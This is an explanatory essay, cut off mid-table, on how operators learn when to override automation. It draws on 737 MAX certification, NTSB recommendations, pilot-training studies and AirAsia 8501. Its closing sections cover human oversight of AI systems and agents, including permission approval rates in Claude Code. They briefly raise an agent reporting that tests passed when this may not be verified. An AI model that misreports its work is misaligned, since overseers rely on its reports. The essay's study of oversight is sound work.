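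Boeing used the same assumptions for the flight controls on all its models. The third assumption closely follows the FAA's flight-test guidance, which treated the forces after a failure as short-lived because the pilot would immediately trim them away.

Manufacturers rate each failure as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure may reduce the crew's control of the aircraft or increase their workload, while a catastrophic one would probably kill people and destroy the aircraft. If all four assumptions hold, an unwanted MCAS movement is fairly manageable. The nose drops, the pilot pulls back and re-trims, and if the stabiliser keeps moving, the crew recognises a runaway and cuts power to its motor. Boeing therefore rated the failure major in normal flight.

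The rating determined how much protection Boeing had to build in. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing's assessment did not rate MCAS as dangerous enough to need redundant features such as a second angle-of-attack sensor. In effect, Boeing was relying on the pilot as the backup for a single sensor.

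Boeing tested pilots in a simulator without reproducing all the effects of a failed sensor. In the tests, the pilots saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop, and felt the column become heavier. In a real sensor failure, the stick shaker would also have activated, and alerts would have warned them that the speed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed. The NTSB found that neither the tests nor the written assessment had considered how these alerts might affect a pilot's choice of procedure.

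At a meeting in June 2016, Boeing's engineers discussed a faulty sensor giving a falsely high reading that set off MCAS. They concluded that other systems, such as the stick-shaker, would react as well, that MCAS was "small in comparison", and that they did not need to redesign it. They could have drawn the opposite conclusion, since a pilot may easily overlook a small effect while dealing with several large ones.

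Boeing also underestimated the danger of repeated MCAS activations. Two days before that meeting, an engineer had written that a pilot could fight MCAS "and over time find themselves in a large mistrim", but saw no safety issue beyond that. Boeing later told the FAA that its engineers and test pilots had considered repeated activations no worse than a single one. After the Lion Air crash, Indonesian investigators found in a simulator that two uncorrected activations made the column too heavy to move.

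### Four seconds and ten seconds

Boeing also had evidence that some pilots might respond too slowly. In November 2012 one of its engineers emailed colleagues about a simulator test in which two pilots had faced a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn, a steadily tightening turn used in flight testing. One pilot, helped by teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to use the cutout switch and judged the failure catastrophic, because the aircraft had picked up too much speed to recover. The engineer asked whether Boeing should treat the failure as catastrophic "with the assumption that not all pilots will recognize it quickly enough".

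Boeing recorded both results in six versions of an internal document between 2015 and 2018, describing four seconds as typical. It told the House Committee that it could find no record of sharing any version with the FAA. Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, told the committee's staff that he had approved MCAS without knowing about the ten-second result.

The slow pilot was flying an extreme manoeuvre and the "major" rating applied to normal flight, so the result does not directly contradict the rating. It should still have worried Boeing. Two pilots are far too few to show what is typical, and both were test pilots, who are likely to be better prepared than most for a sudden failure. In March 2016 Boeing increased the most MCAS could move the stabiliser from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It had pilots reassess the hazards in a simulator and kept the same rating, and the document's account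 of the reaction times stayed almost the same.

The four-second figure matched FAA guidance, which assumed that pilots would recognise and deal with a runaway stabiliser in that time. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of aviation regulators that examined the MAX's certification, found no studies to support the guidance and noted that pilots in real accidents could take much longer. The experiments from the early 1980s had already suggested allowing at least twice as long for a response to an alert. In Beringer and Harris's experiment, pilots took between 3.6 and 15.8 seconds to respond when a runaway pitched the nose down, a range that would include both of Boeing's pilots.

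### Two crews and the same fault

The Lion Air crew that landed safely and the crew of flight 610, the aircraft's next flight, faced the same sensor fault and very similar alarms, according to the NTSB. On both flights, the captain's stick-shaker was active from the moment the nose lifted for take-off, and airspeed and altitude alerts followed. The first captain also reported a warning light for the system that controls how heavy the control column feels.

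The first crew countered several MCAS movements before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain cut power to the stabiliser motor with the cutout switches, then briefly restored it. The problem returned, which showed that something was driving the motor. The crew also worked through three checklists, for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabiliser, but only the last dealt with MCAS.

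The crew of flight 610 also spent some time on the airspeed and altitude problem. The first officer asked air traffic control to confirm their altitude, and later their speed. The crew never used the cutout switches, although they had about six more minutes to do so after retracting the flaps for the second time.

On both flights, the crew gained more time to diagnose the fault each time they trimmed the nose back up, so there was no single deadline four or ten seconds after the first movement. But the corrections also took attention away from the diagnosis, and each had to be almost complete. The first crew found the cause while their corrections were still good enough. On flight 610, the last few corrections fell short and the crew ran out of time.

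The alarms were so similar that they cannot explain by themselves why one crew succeeded. The NTSB lists training and previous experience among the factors in how quickly a pilot recognises a failure. It also said in a statement that its report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions, which it left to the countries leading the investigations. Three crews, including the Ethiopian one, faced this fault, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. Designers should expect responses to vary this much and make sure that the slower ones are survivable.

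### What the NTSB recommended

In September 2019 the NTSB (2019) made seven recommendations to the FAA:

- **A-19-10:** Require Boeing to consider how all the alerts and indications that might accompany a failure would affect pilots' responses on the MAX. Where needed, Boeing should change the design, procedures or training so that a response it did not expect is less likely and less dangerous.
- **A-19-11:** Require the same for all other airliners with US type certificates.
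- **A-19-12:** Notify regulators in other countries and encourage them to check whether their own processes have the same weakness.
- **A-19-13:** Develop robust methods for testing assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to serious failures.
- **A-19-14:** Write those methods into FAA rules and guidance, and re-examine the assumptions that existing guidance allows.
- **A-19-15:** Develop design standards for diagnostic tools that show pilots more clearly what has failed and what to do first.
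- **A-19-16:** Require airliners to have such tools.

Indonesia's final report on the Lion Air crash repeated all seven, according to NTSB testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee.

In its summary of the 737 MAX's return to service, the FAA (2022) lists the crew's recognition and response as a separate safety issue. The redesign made a quick response less important, because MCAS can no longer keep moving the stabiliser until the elevators cannot counter it.

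Progress on the wider recommendations has been slower. In August 2024 the FAA issued new rules for safety assessments. *System Safety Assessments* (2024) lists four NTSB recommendations that the rules address, none of them among the seven from 2019. However, one of the four, from 2014, is on a similar subject. In it, the NTSB asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their safety assessments when a design uses new technology. The FAA put guidance on this into its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which replaced the 1988 guidance that the NTSB had criticised.

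However, a manufacturer may struggle to justify its assumptions about pilots because the methods requested in A-19-13 are still missing or incomplete. Cardosi and colleagues wrote in February 2024 that no valid method or data source could reliably predict how pilots would behave in actual operations. Manufacturers sometimes measure response times and error rates but rarely publish them. The FAA was compiling pilot performance data at the time. It also set up a task force whose remit includes assumptions about how reliably pilots perform in unexpected, stressful events, according to the FAA's *Task Force on Human Factors in Aviation Safety Aviation Rulemaking Committee*.

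A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA's operational evaluations to use airline pilots with varying levels of experience, including some from foreign airlines. FAA staff whom Cardosi and colleagues interviewed welcomed the airline pilots, but several objected to using foreign ones, arguing that differences in training and culture would make the results harder to interpret. This concern is reasonable for a test with two or three crews, but testing more crews would be better than excluding foreign pilots, since foreign airlines also buy these aircraft and both MAX crashes happened to foreign crews.

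The manufacturers have done some of the work on methods themselves. Their trade association, GAMA (2023), reviewed the human-factors recommendations that followed the MAX accidents, including those on pilot response time. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a method for predicting crew errors, which GAMA published in December 2024. A year later, GAMA published *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025), a guide to choosing representative pilots. These could help the FAA carry out A-19-13, but they are the industry's methods for checking its own assumptions, not regulatory requirements.

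Progress appears to be slowest on better diagnostic tools. In October 2024, five years after the NTSB asked for design standards, an advisory subcommittee urged in a report to the FAA (2024) that research on advanced alerting systems begin "as soon as possible", and expected the project to take several years. Until the FAA has standards, it has little basis for requiring the tools under A-19-16.

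### Watching a machine that rarely fails

The Lion Air crews were flying by hand and could feel the column getting heavier. An operator who is only watching an automatic system may have no such cue. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published an influential experiment on this problem in 1993, and Parasuraman and other colleagues summarised related work in 1996. Gawron describes one study from the 1996 summary in which people used a joystick to track a target and managed a simulated aircraft's fuel while checking its engines for malfunctions. They detected 70% of the malfunctions when they checked the engines themselves, but less than 40% when an automatic system did the checking and they had to catch what it missed. Among pilots, the figure was below 60%.

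In another experiment by the same group, people caught fewer of the automation's failures when it was more reliable. Later work supports this finding. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites a study in which people detected more failures when reliability was lower, but still did worse than those who performed the task by hand. Making automation a little less reliable would therefore be a poor way to keep operators alert, because it would add failures without bringing detection back to the level of manual work.

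Some older experiments found the opposite. In 1977, Ephrath and Curry tested 15 professional pilots on simulated landings in zero visibility. The pilots controlled the aircraft's sideways path, its pitch, both or neither by hand, with the autopilot doing the rest. They missed failures only in the part they were controlling by hand. But at about the same time, Kessel and Wickens repeatedly found that people tracking a moving target noticed a change in the system sooner if they were steering than if they were watching.

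In 1981, Rouse suggested an explanation that fits both results. Steering helps people detect a failure if they can feel it through the controls and the steering doesn't take up most of their attention. Landing an aircraft by hand in zero visibility is much harder than following a target on a screen. Kessel and Wickens also found that the type of distraction mattered. Mental arithmetic made people worse at detecting failures when they were watching, while a second tracking task did so when they were steering. An operator who is monitoring a machine may therefore be especially likely to miss a failure while doing work that involves thinking, such as reading a checklist or talking to a controller.

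Researchers often describe poor monitoring as complacency, meaning that the operator trusts the machine too much and checks it too rarely. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review, supports Bainbridge's point that people cannot sustain close attention for long in any case. Mind wandering may be part of the reason. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* hypothesised that people's minds would wander more when they supervised more reliable automation, but its experiment with 16 employees of a French aerospace laboratory found no link between the two. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. If the finding holds, though, telling operators to trust their machines less would not stop their attention from drifting.

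All of these experiments had to make the automation fail far more often than it does in service, or there would have been no failures to detect during the session. Some operators work with systems that fail once in ten million hours of use. No laboratory can reproduce that, so the detection rates probably overstate how well people who monitor such systems notice failures. On the other hand, a dangerous failure in an aircraft or a plant often has much more obvious effects than a missed reading on a computer screen. The experiments are therefore better evidence that monitoring degrades detection than of how many failures a particular operator will miss.

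### When the machine hands over control

Cars with partial automation steer and control their speed while the driver watches the road, and the driver must take over if the system makes a mistake. Many cars check that the driver is ready by measuring small forces on the steering wheel. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a study of why such systems switch off, points out that drivers can defeat this check by hanging an object on the wheel. Even when the driver's hand is on the wheel, the check does not show whether the driver has noticed a hazard such as a stopped lorry ahead.

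If the car detects an inattentive driver, it may switch off its automation, and some systems then lock the driver out of it. This discourages misuse over time, but it immediately gives control to a driver just detected as inattentive. The study proposes that the automation should disengage only when its estimated reliability is lower than the driver's. A car that followed this rule might keep steering on a clear road while it tried to get the driver's attention. The rule is hard to apply when the system's fault also affects its estimate of its own reliability, as happened with MCAS, which could not detect that its sensor was wrong.

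*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early experiments in which people needed more than 20 seconds to take control of highly automated inland vessels, even in simplified scenarios. Survey results suggest that an officer on a conventional merchant ship may need minutes to reach the controls and understand the situation. In another study, operators in a remote control centre performed worse when they supervised three vessels than when they supervised one, and the outcome differed substantially depending on whether they had 20 or 60 seconds to respond.

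A draft international code for autonomous ships would require that people be able to take control immediately. Even if the control works at once, the person may need a minute to decide what to do with it. Christensen and colleagues therefore tried to extend the time available instead of speeding up the operator. In their system, an alert calls the operator while an AI model that can interpret camera images chooses a cautious manoeuvre from a short list of safe options, which includes staying put. The operator can override the model's choice with a joystick at any moment.

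The researchers tested the choice of manoeuvre on 40 harbour scenes. In scenes with a fire nearby, the system kept the vessel farther from the fire than simpler methods that considered only the positions of obstacles. Models that answered in less than ten seconds interpreted the scenes almost as well as slower ones. A trial on the water showed that the whole sequence from alert to handover could work. The system is still a proof of concept, and the AI's choice could be wrong, which would give the operator something else to diagnose. Holding position is a much better temporary measure for a small boat in a harbour than for a loaded tanker, and an aircraft cannot do it.

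## How operators learn when to override

Extra time helps operators only if they know what to look for. In October 2026, the pilot Alex Fiorini told a business-aviation safety meeting that pilots must know when cockpit automation stops helping, according to Aviation Week's *Pilot Urges Fellow Aviators To Recognize Automation's Limits* (2026). Pilots still have to learn how to recognize when that happens.

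An operator has to learn when to use an override, how to use it, and how the system behaves afterwards. The Trident crew at Staines knew which lever disabled the stick-pusher and what would happen when they pulled it, but they misjudged whether they should pull it. The Ethiopian Airlines crew chose the right switches for the fault they had, but then could not trim the aircraft.

The action is the easiest of the three to teach. A trainer can demonstrate it in minutes and see at once whether the operator has learned it. It is much harder to check whether the operator would recognise when to use it, because the trainer has usually just told them when.

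### What a drill leaves out

Drills in which every case requires an override can reduce missed overrides, but they give no practice at avoiding needless ones. Suppose a trainer gives pilots 20 simulator cases, all of them stabiliser faults that require the cutout switches. A pilot who flips the switches whenever the trim wheel moves will get all 20 right, and so will a pilot who can tell a runaway from other trim movement. If ten of the cases are instead normal automatic trim or a different fault that doesn't require the switches, the first pilot will get those ten wrong and the trainer will find out.

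*Line Pilot Performance of Memory Items* describes how Howard Au, then at Boeing, tested what pilots remember when a test is unannounced. At their airline's crew base, 16 Boeing 737 pilots sat in front of a cockpit poster and talked through five emergencies. Au told them the research was about the 737's alerting system, and excluded one pilot who guessed its real purpose. The other 15 had taken their last proficiency check an average of six months earlier.

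Many of the pilots' mistakes were in choosing a checklist, before they had begun its first step. In one scenario an engine was surging, and only two pilots found the right checklist, one of them after Au had used the word "surging". The others picked checklists for a fire, an overheating engine or an engine failure. Au counted 23 errors in choosing a checklist and attributed 20 of them to pilots fixing on a single cue, such as a banging noise, and picking a checklist that seemed to match it.

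Pilots did better with the runaway stabiliser. Only one chose the wrong checklist, but four added steps of their own. All four tried to trim against the movement with the thumb switches, and one would also have engaged the other autopilot, hoping it did not have the same fault. Au scored the extra steps as errors because they were not in the checklist, although one pilot in the study had once stopped a real runaway with the thumb switches. On the MAX, trimming against the movement would have been useful, but because MCAS paused after each correction, a pilot could easily have thought the problem was over.

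Talking through an emergency in front of a poster removes the danger and the competing alarms, which should make the task easier, but it also removes the feel of the controls, which might have helped. Au's results are therefore better evidence that pilots confuse similar emergencies than of how often they would do so in flight.

Pilots can also misuse an action they know well. In 2009 the crew of Colgan Air flight 3407 pulled back on the controls during a stall, overriding the automatic protection meant to lower the nose, and the aircraft crashed at Clarence Center, New York. The study *Effects of unexpected event urgency and flight scenario familiarity on pilot trainees* attributes the crash to a misjudgement caused by an unexpected stall, and more practice at pulling back would not have prevented that misjudgement.

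### Writing the conditions down

A manual can describe when to use an override by the underlying cause of the problem or by a visible sign of it. An instruction based on cause, such as "Use the cutout switches if a false sensor reading is driving the trim", covers every form the fault might take, but the pilot has to diagnose the fault before following it. The pilot can act at once on an instruction based on a sign, such as "Use the cutout switches if the trim wheel keeps turning". However, another fault may produce the same sign, and the fault the instruction is meant to address may not produce it.

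A third way is to name neither, as in the Sydney crew's manual, which instructed them to disengage automation whenever they doubted it. This kind of instruction covers failures nobody has thought of. It suits an autopilot, which a crew can disconnect with little risk, better than a stick-pusher near the ground.

Whether pilots use the 737's runaway-stabiliser procedure can depend on the word "continuous". Boeing told the NTSB that pilots would recognise "continuous" unintended nose-down trim as a runaway and follow the procedure. The word fits a motor that has stuck on, which keeps the trim wheel spinning until somebody stops it.

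With MCAS, a pilot would have seen the trim wheel make a series of short movements, stopping after each one. The wheel on a 737 also turns by itself in normal flight, when the older Speed Trim function adjusts the stabiliser, so movement alone was no reason for alarm. A pilot who had learned the condition for a runaway exactly as written could reasonably have decided that this was not one.

The procedure also included a test in which the pilot relaxed the column and flipped the cutout switches if the trim moved. But MCAS waited five seconds after each use of the thumb switches, so a pilot who trimmed, relaxed the column and watched for three seconds would have seen no movement.

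### What the FAA added in November 2018

On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the US regulator sent MAX operators an emergency order. The published version, FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018), gave them three days to revise the flight manual. It kept the existing procedure and added a note. If the aircraft received a false angle-of-attack reading, the note said, the trim system could move the stabiliser nose-down "in increments lasting up to 10 seconds". Pilots were to use the runaway procedure if they saw nose-down trim that nobody had commanded, together with at least one of these:

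- the stick-shaker operating on one side only, continuously or on and off
- the red and black minimum-speed bar showing on one side only
- nose-down control forces that kept increasing
- an alert that the two sides disagreed about airspeed, altitude or (on aircraft with that option) angle of attack
- a warning light for the system that sets how heavy the column feels
- an autopilot that disengaged or would not engage

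This was an improvement because intermittent movement now counted. The note also gave the cause and the signs, so a pilot who understood the cause could make sense of a list that might otherwise look arbitrary.

But most of the listed signs also suggest other problems, such as unreliable airspeed, and on the Lion Air flights several of them began well before MCAS activated. Only the trim movement itself distinguished this fault, and a pilot dealing with the other signs was likely to notice it last.

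The note referred to MCAS only as a flight-computer command that improved the aircraft's handling. It did not mention that the function worked only with the flaps up, or that it would pause for five seconds whenever pilots trimmed. A crew could have used either fact to check their diagnosis.

The note was weakest on what happened afterwards. It told pilots to leave the switches in cutout for the rest of the flight and said they could then trim by hand, but it didn't warn them that the wheel might be too heavy to turn at high speed. The advice that mattered most to the Ethiopian crew was to relieve the force on the column with electric trim before using the cutout switches, but this came only near the end and was phrased as an option.

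The FAA estimated that revising a manual to comply with the directive would take one hour per aircraft and cost $85, or $3,825 for all 45 MAX aircraft on the US register. The directive did not require any pilot to practise the procedure.

Two years later the FAA took a different view of training. It had evaluated new checklists with regulators from Brazil, Canada and the European Union, using airline pilots of varied experience. FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020), which replaced the 2018 order, reports their conclusion that MAX pilots needed special training on the ground and in a full flight simulator. The FAA also chose topics for pilots' regular refresher training. The revised runaway checklist covers continuous trim movement as well as movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions, which would have included movement caused by MCAS. To use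 it, pilots now also have to know what appropriate movement looks like.

### Rehearsed and unrehearsed emergencies

The best-known evidence that drills fail to teach recognition comes from an experiment published in 2013 by Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams. They tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the society that published the study, reports that all 18 responded correctly when the emergencies matched those practised in training, but that the pilots often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies were presented in unfamiliar ways.

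The emergencies included a stall, an engine failure and wind shear (a sudden change in the wind that can push an aircraft towards the ground). The same pilots had just handled these emergencies well, so they must have had the skills to do so. Geven argued that recognising an emergency in its many forms is a separate skill that people have to learn, and that standard drills leave it out. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, because surprise may also have made the pilots worse at carrying out steps they had correctly chosen.

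Annemarie Landman, a Dutch researcher, found a similar effect when 20 airline pilots had to recover from one expected and one unexpected stall. They had more trouble following the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them. Landman told the psychology news site PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in predictable scenarios may be "brittle". Landman added that it was still unclear how to train pilots for surprise, and whether trainers needed to surprise them or put them under stress.

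Landman's team published a first answer later that year. They had another 20 airline pilots fly a simulated light aircraft with two propellers, which behaved differently from an airliner. Each pilot flew 14 short practice runs, about half an hour in all, and on each run either an engine or the rudder failed. The researchers told ten of the pilots what would fail before each new exercise and had them repeat it under the same conditions. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. The researchers mixed this group's exercises together, varied the timing of the failure, the wind and other details, and explained the fault after the first attempt.

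In the test, the pilots took off from a different airport, the right engine gradually lost more than half its thrust, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. To land safely, a pilot had to realise that below about 80 knots the remaining controls could not hold the aircraft straight against the pull of the good engine. Nobody had taught them how to land in this condition, but they had practised with each of the faults that caused it.

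| | Varied practice | Predictable practice |
|---|---|---|
| Landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Came down somewhere else | 1 | 4 |
| Lost control in the air | 0 | 4 |
| Engine power at 80 knots, average | 19% | 56% |

When three pilots in the predictable group lost control, they added power. This is a sensible reaction in many aircraft that are flying too slowly, but it made things worse in this one. The pilots had learned what to do with the throttle, but not when doing it would be harmful.

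The pilots in the varied group had often looked worse during practice because they took longer to work out what had failed. A trainer who judged the two courses by how smoothly the sessions went would probably have chosen the wrong one. This is awkward for airlines, which must show that their pilots meet a standard and so have a reason to prefer sessions that pilots pass easily.

The benefit may not extend to every kind of surprise. In another test, the airspeed display slowly drifted away from the true speed, a fault neither group had practised. The varied group took 118 seconds on average to identify it and the predictable group took 136, a difference that could be due to chance. The varied group seems to have gained a better understanding of uneven engine power, but perhaps little else. With ten pilots in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a modest general benefit.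 It also changed variety and uncertainty together, so it cannot show which helped more. The pilots took the test soon after practising, so nobody knows how long the advantage would have lasted.

### Letting trainees see the machine fail

In Landman's experiment, pilots had to cope with an aircraft malfunction. Operators also have to learn to doubt a machine that appears to be working. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested whether people learn this better from experience than from a warning. They had 24 people supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, a computer aid diagnosed the fault and suggested what to do. During training, some participants saw the aid make wrong diagnoses, while the others were only told that it could.

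Participants could check the aid's diagnosis against the system's own readings. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a later version of the task in which two to four readings, each a mouse click away, were enough to confirm or reject most diagnoses. When the aid eventually gave a wrong diagnosis in the 2008 experiment, 21% of participants still followed it. Most people who made this mistake had not checked the necessary readings. The tendency to skip checks was stronger among those who had never seen the aid fail.

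So letting trainees see a failure helps, and a warning is a poor substitute, but it is less clear how much it helps. In a companion experiment with a similar task, 75% of participants followed the wrong diagnosis, so neither percentage is a reliable guide to what would happen in a real control room. Participants in this research were also learning an unfamiliar simulation. An experienced plant operator might check more because they know what can go wrong, or less because the aid has been right for years.

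Manzey and colleagues found that a failure of an automated aid affected people's trust more than a period in which it worked properly. They also found that people follow wrong advice for different reasons. Some don't check, some check and dismiss what they find, and some look at a contradictory reading without taking it in. Telling trainees to check more will not help the last group, who have already looked. A trainer could ask them to say what reading they expect before they open it, although these experiments did not test that.

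Trainees who see the machine fail in half their exercises may greatly overestimate how often it fails and override it needlessly. Trainers can't reproduce the true rate, since a fault that occurs once in a million flights would never come up in training. But they can tell trainees how rare the fault is and include plenty of exercises in which the machine looks wrong but is right, such as one where a stick-pusher operates when the crew can see no reason for it.

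### How quickly the knowledge fades

Pilots typically study their memorised procedures before each check, which they take every six or twelve months, so the check shows how they perform at their best. The pilots in Au's study had not prepared, so their mistakes are probably closer to what an airline could expect on an ordinary day.

Some manual flying skills fade faster than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and Recker, 2014) reports tests of 16 airline pilots in a 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and handle the aircraft fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Mengelkoch and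 colleagues (1971) also found that, four months after learning to fly on instruments in a simulator, people had forgotten a good deal of the procedures but much less of the handling.

This makes some current safety advice look incomplete. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a US safety committee for private and business flying warned that overreliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes into terrain. Pilots who never fly by hand will get worse at it. But if pilots lose the ability to recognise a failure sooner than the ability to handle the aircraft, an hour of hand-flying in good weather with every instrument working will not maintain the skill they lose first.

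A checklist can make up for some forgetting. Au cites an earlier study in which crews made an emergency descent either from memory or by reading the checklist. The crews who read it took longer to complete the steps but reached a safe altitude sooner, because the others sometimes forgot the speedbrake, which helps the aircraft descend faster. A checklist helps much less with knowing when to use a procedure, because the pilot has to recognise the emergency before choosing the checklist.

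### What a simulator cannot show

*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* reports that pilots who were more severely startled during simulated emergencies became slower at a second task that involved listening for sounds. A real emergency may startle pilots more, and slow them further, because they know a simulator can't kill them. But when the researchers compared whole scenarios, the more startling ones did not produce the slowest responses, probably because workload and other differences mattered more. It is therefore not obvious that making training frightening would be better than making it varied.

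No experiment has followed pilots from two kinds of training into real emergencies, and one would be very hard to run. A hypothetical airline with 10,000 pilots, each flying 400 flights a year with two pilots to a cockpit, would operate two million flights a year. If a particular fault occurred once in a million flights, two crews a year would face it. Comparing just 20 crews from each kind of training would take 20 years, and by then the airline would have replaced many of its aircraft.

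Accident reports fill some of the gap, but they mostly describe crews who failed. Hancock, Cruit and colleagues (2022) therefore also examined successful flights in *Relevant Research Assessment Concerning Pilot Response to Unexpected Events*, a review for the FAA. They predict that unexpected events will become rarer and less alike as automation improves. If so, past accidents will be less useful for anticipating the next one, and trainers will have more reason to teach principles that apply to many faults, as Landman's varied practice appears to have done.

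### AirAsia 8501: learning by watching

Operators also learn from colleagues, technicians and whatever worked last time. On 28 December 2014, an AirAsia Airbus A320 flying from Surabaya, Indonesia, to Singapore stalled and fell into the Java Sea, killing all 162 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee published its final report a year later.

A cracked solder joint in the electronics that limit how far the rudder can move at high speed caused an intermittent fault. The airline's maintenance records listed the fault 23 times in the year before the crash. Each time it occurred in flight, the cockpit display showed a caution with instructions to switch the two flight augmentation computers off and on again, one after the other, using buttons on the overhead panel.

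Three days before the accident, the same captain had encountered the fault on the ground at Surabaya. The captain watched an engineer reset the computers by pulling their circuit breakers to cut the power, then pushing them back in. According to the investigators, the captain asked whether a pilot could do the same if the fault came back, and the engineer said they could whenever the instruction appeared on the cockpit display.

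On the accident flight, the caution appeared four times in about a quarter of an hour. After each of the first three, the crew followed the displayed procedure. After the fourth, the flight recorder showed a different pattern, matching the one from when the engineer pulled the breakers on the ground. The investigators concluded that someone in the cockpit had probably pulled them in flight.

This reset had carried almost no risk on the ground because the aircraft was standing still. In the air, losing both computers disconnected the autopilot and the automatic throttle and put the flight controls into a mode without the A320's usual stall protection. The rudder moved slightly and the aircraft rolled left. Nobody corrected the roll for about nine seconds, and the bank reached more than 50 degrees. The first officer then pulled back on the sidestick. The aircraft climbed steeply to around 38,000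 feet, stalled, and did not recover.

The captain had learned the action correctly by watching, but could not see that it was safe only because the aircraft was parked, or what it would switch off in flight. The engineer's answer sounded like a condition for using it, but was easy to misunderstand. The display did show an instruction to reset the computers, but the crew was supposed to do this with the buttons.

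A formal ban on pulling breakers in flight might not have prevented this, because the approved procedure kept failing to fix the fault and the crew had seen something else appear to work. A better lesson would have included the reason not to pull them in flight. An engineer could have explained in a minute that the autopilot and stall protection depend on these computers in the air, while nothing depends on them on the ground. The airline could also have removed the temptation by repairing the fault, which had come back 23 times.

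### When nobody can list the failures

The FAA could list the signs of a false angle-of-attack reading because Boeing's engineers could trace what the reading did to each system. Nobody can write a list like that for most modern AI systems. Developers train them on very large numbers of examples, and the resulting behaviour is not written down as rules. Testing will reveal some of their mistakes, but developers cannot work out the rest by studying the design.

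Hancock and colleagues argue that "if-then" checklists cannot cover the growing number of states an advanced aircraft can be in, and that anyone who relies on increasingly autonomous systems faces the same problem. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on supervising such systems, lists questions that a user should be able to ask, including when the system fails and how to correct its errors. Nobody fully knows when a learned system will fail, so operators need other kinds of evidence to decide when to override it.

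One cue for overriding is a sign that the system is uncertain. It may report low confidence, answer the same question differently when the user rewords it, or do something the user did not ask for. These signs are worth teaching, but operators can't rely on them to appear. MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading without signaling any uncertainty, and an AI system can report high confidence when it is wrong.

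Operators can also learn when to override from a record of the system's known weak areas. If a hospital finds that its image-reading software makes more errors on scans from an older machine, it can tell doctors to read those scans themselves first. A rule like this is easy to learn and apply, but it can suddenly go out of date, because a new version of the software may fix the old weakness and introduce another. Trainers then have to tell doctors to stop following a rule that was correct for the previous version.

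The third is a check against information the system did not produce. The Air New Zealand crew at Apia compared their altitude with their distance from the airport, and the false glideslope signal could not affect either. Someone using an AI system to write software can run the tests instead of relying on its statement that they passed. The sources being compared need to be independent, so that one fault does not affect them all. On the Lufthansa flight out of Bilbao, the computers compared three angle-of-attack vanes and accepted the readings from the two that had frozen together.

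Conditions this loose will produce more needless overrides than a precise list of signs would. That is tolerable if an override only means pausing the system to look, but much less so if it means taking over a moving vehicle. Experience may help operators learn when not to intervene. Saghafian and colleagues cite research on the remote monitoring of ships in which skilled operators were better at avoiding unnecessary interventions, even when several alarms were sounding.

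### What users of AI agents do as they gain experience

AI agents carry out tasks with many steps, such as editing a program's files and running commands. A user can usually override an agent by refusing permission when it asks to do something or by interrupting it while it works. The AI developer Anthropic measured both among users of its programming agent, Claude Code, in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

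New users let the agent act without asking permission in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with around 750 sessions of experience. This difference may not be a sign of complacency, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the work the agent does after one message from the user), compared with about 5% for new users.

Anthropic's interpretation is that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something needs correcting. This is plausible because users who approve every step can stop a mistake by saying no, so they have less need to interrupt. Once they stop approving steps, they have to interrupt to stop a mistake. Approval may not have been much of a safeguard anyway. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of the permission requests they see, which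 is higher than the share of drug-interaction alerts that clinicians override.

The figures do not show that experienced users have become better at overriding. People who were bad at supervising the agent may have stopped using it before their 750th session, and those who stayed may give it harder work that needs more correction. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with mistakes. Anthropic found that users also stopped the agent because it was slow or they already had what they needed.

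Counting interruptions would not show how many were justified, even if every one were an attempt to correct an error. In a hypothetical example, two people each supervise an agent for 1,000 turns, and the agent goes wrong in 20 of them.

| | Interruptions | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 50 | 16 | 4 | 34 |
| Second user | 90 | 8 | 12 | 82 |

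The second user interrupts almost twice as often but misses three times as many errors. A developer who saw only how often each user interrupts might think the second was more careful. To judge which user is more careful, someone has to find out when the agent was wrong. Experts can review a sample of turns, including ones nobody interrupted, or developers can plant known errors in harmless tasks, as Bahner and colleagues did with their life-support system.

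## How knowledge of an override is lost between designer and trainer

A trainer can teach operators about a failure only if someone has told the trainer about it. That knowledge starts with the designer, and different parts of it can be lost at each step on the way to the operator.

| Step | What should be passed on | What can drop out | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designer analyses the hazards | The response that the analysis expects from the operator, and how soon | The expected response never leaves the engineering files | A regulator's specialist who reads the analysis |
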